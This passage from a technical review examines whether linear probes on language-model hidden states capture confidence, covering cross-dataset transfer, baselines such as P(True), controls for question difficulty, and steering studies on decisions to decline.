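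This shows that the direction affects what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. Changing only the model's confidence should change how sure it is, or whether it declines to answer, but leave its answers mostly the same. A direction that makes answers more truthful may be closer to a preference for careful statements over popular myths.

The second intervention erased one direction from the hidden states. In all five models tested, a new probe then scored between 0.48 and 0.51. For a label with two values, removing one well-chosen direction is enough in theory to defeat any linear probe, even if the layer holds many copies of the signal, so these scores don't show that the representation is fragile. The thousand near-copies in the discussion of pooling, for example, would fail this test because they all share a single direction. The test also shows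 only that the erasure damages the researcher's probe, not that the model itself needed the direction.

In the third intervention, the researchers searched for a small set of dimensions that would flip the predicted correctness when swapped between a true answer and a false one. The best sets had between one and five dimensions in the five models. Of the three interventions, only this one limits the number of dimensions involved. The outcome was again predicted correctness, not a decision such as whether to decline a question.

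### From one dataset to another

A probe that works on one set of questions can fail badly on another. The table shows results for probes tested on TruthfulQA and on three other datasets, which cover school science, common sense and fact-checking. In joint training, a probe is trained on several datasets and tested on one that was not among them.

| Model | Trained and tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested on others | Joint training, tested on others |
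|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had an average AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on the other datasets. Joint training raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 in the five instruction-tuned models. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. They are smaller and were not instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction tuning.

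The information was present in each dataset. On HaluEval, a collection of made-up answers, the TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47, which means they mostly ranked false answers above true ones. New probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98, using a direction almost perpendicular to the old one. The success of joint training suggests that the models also represent a signal common to the datasets, but training on one dataset does not favor that signal over features specific to the dataset.

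Using more of the layer made transfer worse. When trained on TruthfulQA and tested on the science questions, a Qwen2-7B probe using all 3,584 dimensions scored 0.50, while one using five dimensions scored 0.64. The larger probe could learn more patterns that hold only in its training data.

Other teams have found similar limits. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better by reading the hidden states at the exact answer tokens, but their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared the correctness directions for science questions, school subjects and TruthfulQA. In two of three small models, these were nearly perpendicular, with absolute cosines below 0.15. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*,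 Klassert (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.90 on one code benchmark, but performance declined in some settings.

Armstrong and colleagues also show that a very consistent signal can represent the wrong thing. They measured the average change in the hidden state when a question was followed by a right answer, compared with no answer at all. The direction of this change was several times more consistent across questions than the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. But it captured the presence of an answer regardless of quality, so using it to choose among possible answers in Gemma-2-2B gave the right one only 27.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the less consistent direction.

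### What hidden states add to the output

A probe is most useful if it provides information that the model's output doesn't. On TruthfulQA, the probes did far better than P(True), which had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.64 in the four models compared. TruthfulQA contains questions that often lead models to make confident mistakes, so output probabilities are unusually misleading there. The probes had almost no advantage on the other datasets. On those datasets, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.95 in Qwen2-7B, and the rule based on two averages had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.97.

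Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) conclude in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* that linear probes can. They fitted two sets of linear models to predict each layer's activity from the layer before, one for questions the language model had answered correctly and one for questions it had got wrong. For a new answer, they checked which set fitted better and combined the results into one score. They trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested on about 14,000 from MMLU.

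| Model | AUROC of the highest output probability | AUROC with the linear models added | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.003 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.796 | 0.005 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.770 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.179 |

Linear readouts clearly can measure uncertainty, but in two of the four models they added almost nothing to the output score that the model already produces with its answer. The large gain in Qwen3-8B is due in large part to its weak output score. The layer-by-layer method was also barely better than an ordinary probe on the hidden states, which scored within 0.001 of it in every model. The advantage of probes was more convincing on open-ended trivia questions, where a probe scored between 0.87 and 0.90 and semantic entropy scored between 0.79 and 0.84.

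A more direct test is to build the best possible predictor of errors from the output, then see how much adding the hidden states improves it. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) did this for a Qwen and a Llama model. On multiple-choice questions, the AUROC rose by 0.029 and 0.060. On a task where an answer was right if an identifier existed in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, although the hidden states predicted errors better there than on the multiple-choice questions. The output alone already predicted errors almost perfectly on that task, so the hidden states could add little. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence and the overall size of the activations removed an average of 57.7% of the probe signal across 13 models.

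Comparisons with output probabilities can also unfairly favour the probe. According to *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026), a widely available software library calculates P(True) at a position where the model tends to write some other token. For Qwen3-4B, the resulting score had an AUROC of only 0.42 on MMLU and 0.19 on trivia, so a probe would look excellent by comparison. *The Confidence Manifold* is unlikely to contain this error, because its P(True) scores on ordinary questions are high.

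Hidden states have a clearer advantage over the confidence that a model states in words. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes beat stated confidence in all three domains it tested. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) found that probes were also better calibrated than stated confidence in models that reason at length before answering, including on benchmarks not used to train the probe. But stated confidence can be a weak baseline. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), it had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.59 for detecting failures, while P(True) reached 0.72 to 0.84 in the same models and also beat the hidden-state probe. So hidden states often contain more information than a model's stated confidence, but only sometimes much more than its output probabilities.

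Even without access to any probabilities, a reader of the answer may do as well as a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the written answer matched or beat hidden-state probes when models generated their own text. To remove such clues, the study then had a model judge proposed endpoints for an ant moving on a grid. The wrong endpoints were correct answers to other puzzles, so a position alone didn't show whether it was right. For short paths, a probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the model's output. For long paths, both were close to chance. This is good evidence that hidden states sometimes contain information missing from the output, though the difference is modest.

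### Difficulty and topic

In language models, as in rats and monkeys, a signal of difficulty can be mistaken for a signal of confidence. A probe that detects hard questions will predict errors even if the model has no estimate of its own chance of being correct.

A probe for confidence can score fairly well by detecting only the topic of a question. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the share of correct answers was 62.2%, 33.3% or 19.5%, depending on the category of question. If the three categories were equally common, a score based only on category would have an AUROC of 0.70. Adding hidden states to features of the prompt improved the accuracy of predictions by about three percentage points or less, and made predictions slightly worse within the category of obscure questions. The paper suggests this is because whether an answer is correct depends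 on the world as well as the model, and the model need not represent it. The decision to decline, by contrast, is made within the model, so some trace of it must exist there.

The standard control, training a probe on random labels, doesn't rule out that the original probe learned only question difficulty instead of the model's confidence. Difficulty is a real property of questions that generalizes to new ones, so such a probe would easily pass.

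Researchers can use other models to measure difficulty. *Knowing Without Naming* predicted a model's failure on each item from how often five other models failed on it. This score had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for a probe on the model's own hidden states. The other models' failures contain no information about this model's internal state, so its errors must be predictable here mostly because the same items are difficult across models. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) propose a related control that compares a probe on a model's own hidden states with a probe on another model's. If the two predict the first model's errors equally well, the signal is probably about the question.

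Comparing two answers to the same question is a stricter test, because topic and difficulty are then identical. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) applied this test to models that pass their activity through the same layers several times. Hidden states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across questions beyond what question difficulty already provided, but they could still separate a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. The remaining signal is smaller than the raw AUROC suggests, but much harder to attribute to other factors.

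Other probes outperform simple baselines. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), probes read the hidden state before the model began its answer and separated known from unknown questions with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. Question length alone reached at most 0.58 and the popularity of the subject at most 0.60, while shuffled labels gave about 0.5. These controls rule out two simple versions of the difficulty explanation. However, the unknown questions were ones the model had failed in all eight attempts, and the comparison excluded the uncertain cases in between, where a confidence estimate would be most useful.

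### Probes trained on induced uncertainty

A probe can also learn too little if the model answers nearly every training question correctly, because the probe then sees few errors and learns to predict success every time. To try to solve this, Hager and colleagues took three models that answered 1,000 easy questions with over 90% accuracy. They damaged each model either by adding dropout to its attention layers or by training it to unlearn easy science questions. They trained the probe on the damaged model's hidden states and errors, then applied it to the undamaged model on much harder science questions.

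The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the probe reading the hidden state after the answer.

| Test questions | Probe trained on | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (36.6% correct) | Undamaged model | 0.741 | 0.455 |
| MMLU-Pro | Model with dropout | 0.708 | 0.100 |
| GPQA (24.7% correct) | Undamaged model | 0.685 | 0.551 |
| GPQA | Model with dropout | 0.624 | 0.179 |

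Calibration improved greatly, but the probes became slightly worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Dropout raised the AUROC in six of the 12 combinations of model, test and reading position and lowered it in the other six. Unlearning raised it in only four. Hager and colleagues therefore compare their method to recalibrating an existing score.

Dropout can worsen calibration on easy questions. On a test that Phi-4, another of the models, answered with 97.9% accuracy, dropout raised the calibration error of the probe that read the hidden state before the answer from 0.065 to 0.267. A probe that has learned to predict frequent errors can become underconfident when there are almost none.

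The experiment also shows that the quality of a confidence estimate can change while the model's units stay the same. Both probes read the same activity from the same neurons in an undamaged Llama model, so a count of its units would have been identical for both probes. On MMLU-Pro, the estimate went from badly overconfident to fairly well calibrated because the weights of the readout changed.

### Whether models use the signal

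A probe could decode a signal that doesn't affect the model's behaviour, as may happen in monkey parietal cortex. Two sets of experiments from Google DeepMind give the best evidence that language models do use internal confidence.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* examines where stated confidence comes from. The prompt contained a trivia question, Gemma 3 27B's own earlier answer, a line break, and then a request to rate its confidence. A language model's activity at one token can't depend on later tokens, so if the model stores an estimate of confidence at the line break, it must have computed that estimate without being asked.

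Steering the activity at the line break along a confidence direction changed the rating the model gave later, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the token just before the rating had its strongest effect in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the model first stores the estimate and then retrieves it. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

The researchers also moved activity at the line break from one question to another. The rating of a high-confidence answer fell when the activity came from a low-confidence question, but hardly changed when it came from another high-confidence question. This makes it unlikely that the line break stores only the answer's content, or that activity from any other question would have had the same effect. The stored estimate also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not.

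Replacing the activity at the line break with its average, one layer at a time, only partly disrupted the ratings. The paper suggests that the estimate may be spread over several layers, or that other pathways may compensate. Counting units at one layer would miss either form of redundancy.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* examines whether models use confidence to decide whether to answer. Four models answered 1,000 difficult multiple-choice questions, first without the option to decline and then with it. Their confidence in the first round predicted whether they would decline in the second, and its effect was about ten times larger than those of the other predictors tested. The analysis controlled for question difficulty, measured by having GPT-4o answer each question 20 times.

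They then built a steering direction for Gemma 3 27B from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. All 50 were correct, so the direction can't simply encode whether an answer is correct. The added activity was 1.5% to 6% of the normal size, much weaker than the steering in the experiments on unknown names. Raising confidence made the model decline to answer less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

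This does test whether the model uses its representation of confidence, but the direction may also represent an inclination to decline, because the researchers chose the 50 answers by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. Based on their statistical analysis, they attribute most of the effect to confidence moving between declining and the real answers, which is very close to the decision itself. The evidence would be more persuasive if a direction built only from the first round, where declining was impossible, also worked.

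The signal that drives behaviour may also differ from the one that best predicts accuracy. In the same study, the confidence that models stated in words helped predict when they would decline, even after controlling for their output probabilities, but it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the direction of a probe for accuracy is nearly perpendicular to the direction behind stated confidence. A probe with a high AUROC may therefore measure something that has little effect on the confidence a model states.

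### Which kinds of robustness these tests measure

The tests cover four of the five senses of "robust", and no single one covers more than two.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AUROC on new questions from the same dataset | Accuracy of readout |
| Calibration error on harder questions | Calibration, and partly transfer |
| Training on one dataset and testing on another | Transfer to new tasks |
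| Steering or swapping activity, then recording ratings or refusals | Use by the system itself |
| Erasing one direction and training a new probe | Whether a linear signal remains, which is none of the five |
| Controls for topic and difficulty | Whether the signal is about the model's answer at all |

None of these experiments measures how well the model's representation of confidence withstands the loss of units, which is the robustness that having many confidence units is supposed to provide. Erasing a direction changes all the units that contribute to it at once. Replacing the activity at the line break removes everything stored there at that layer, whether or not it relates to confidence.

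These tests don't measure how well the confidence signal survives the loss of units. In the imaginary layer of 768 units, the AUROC is the same whether the signal is spread evenly or sits in one unit. In both cases the signal has a single dimension, and erasing it reduces the AUROC to chance. But silencing a random half of the units would only weaken the evenly spread signal, while it would destroy the single-unit signal half the time.

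To measure resistance to damage in a real model, researchers could silence progressively larger random groups of a layer's units and test the original probe each time. They could also train a new probe on the remaining units to tell whether the information is lost or the original probe no longer fits. Recording the model's refusals and stated confidence at each step would show whether the model itself still uses the signal.
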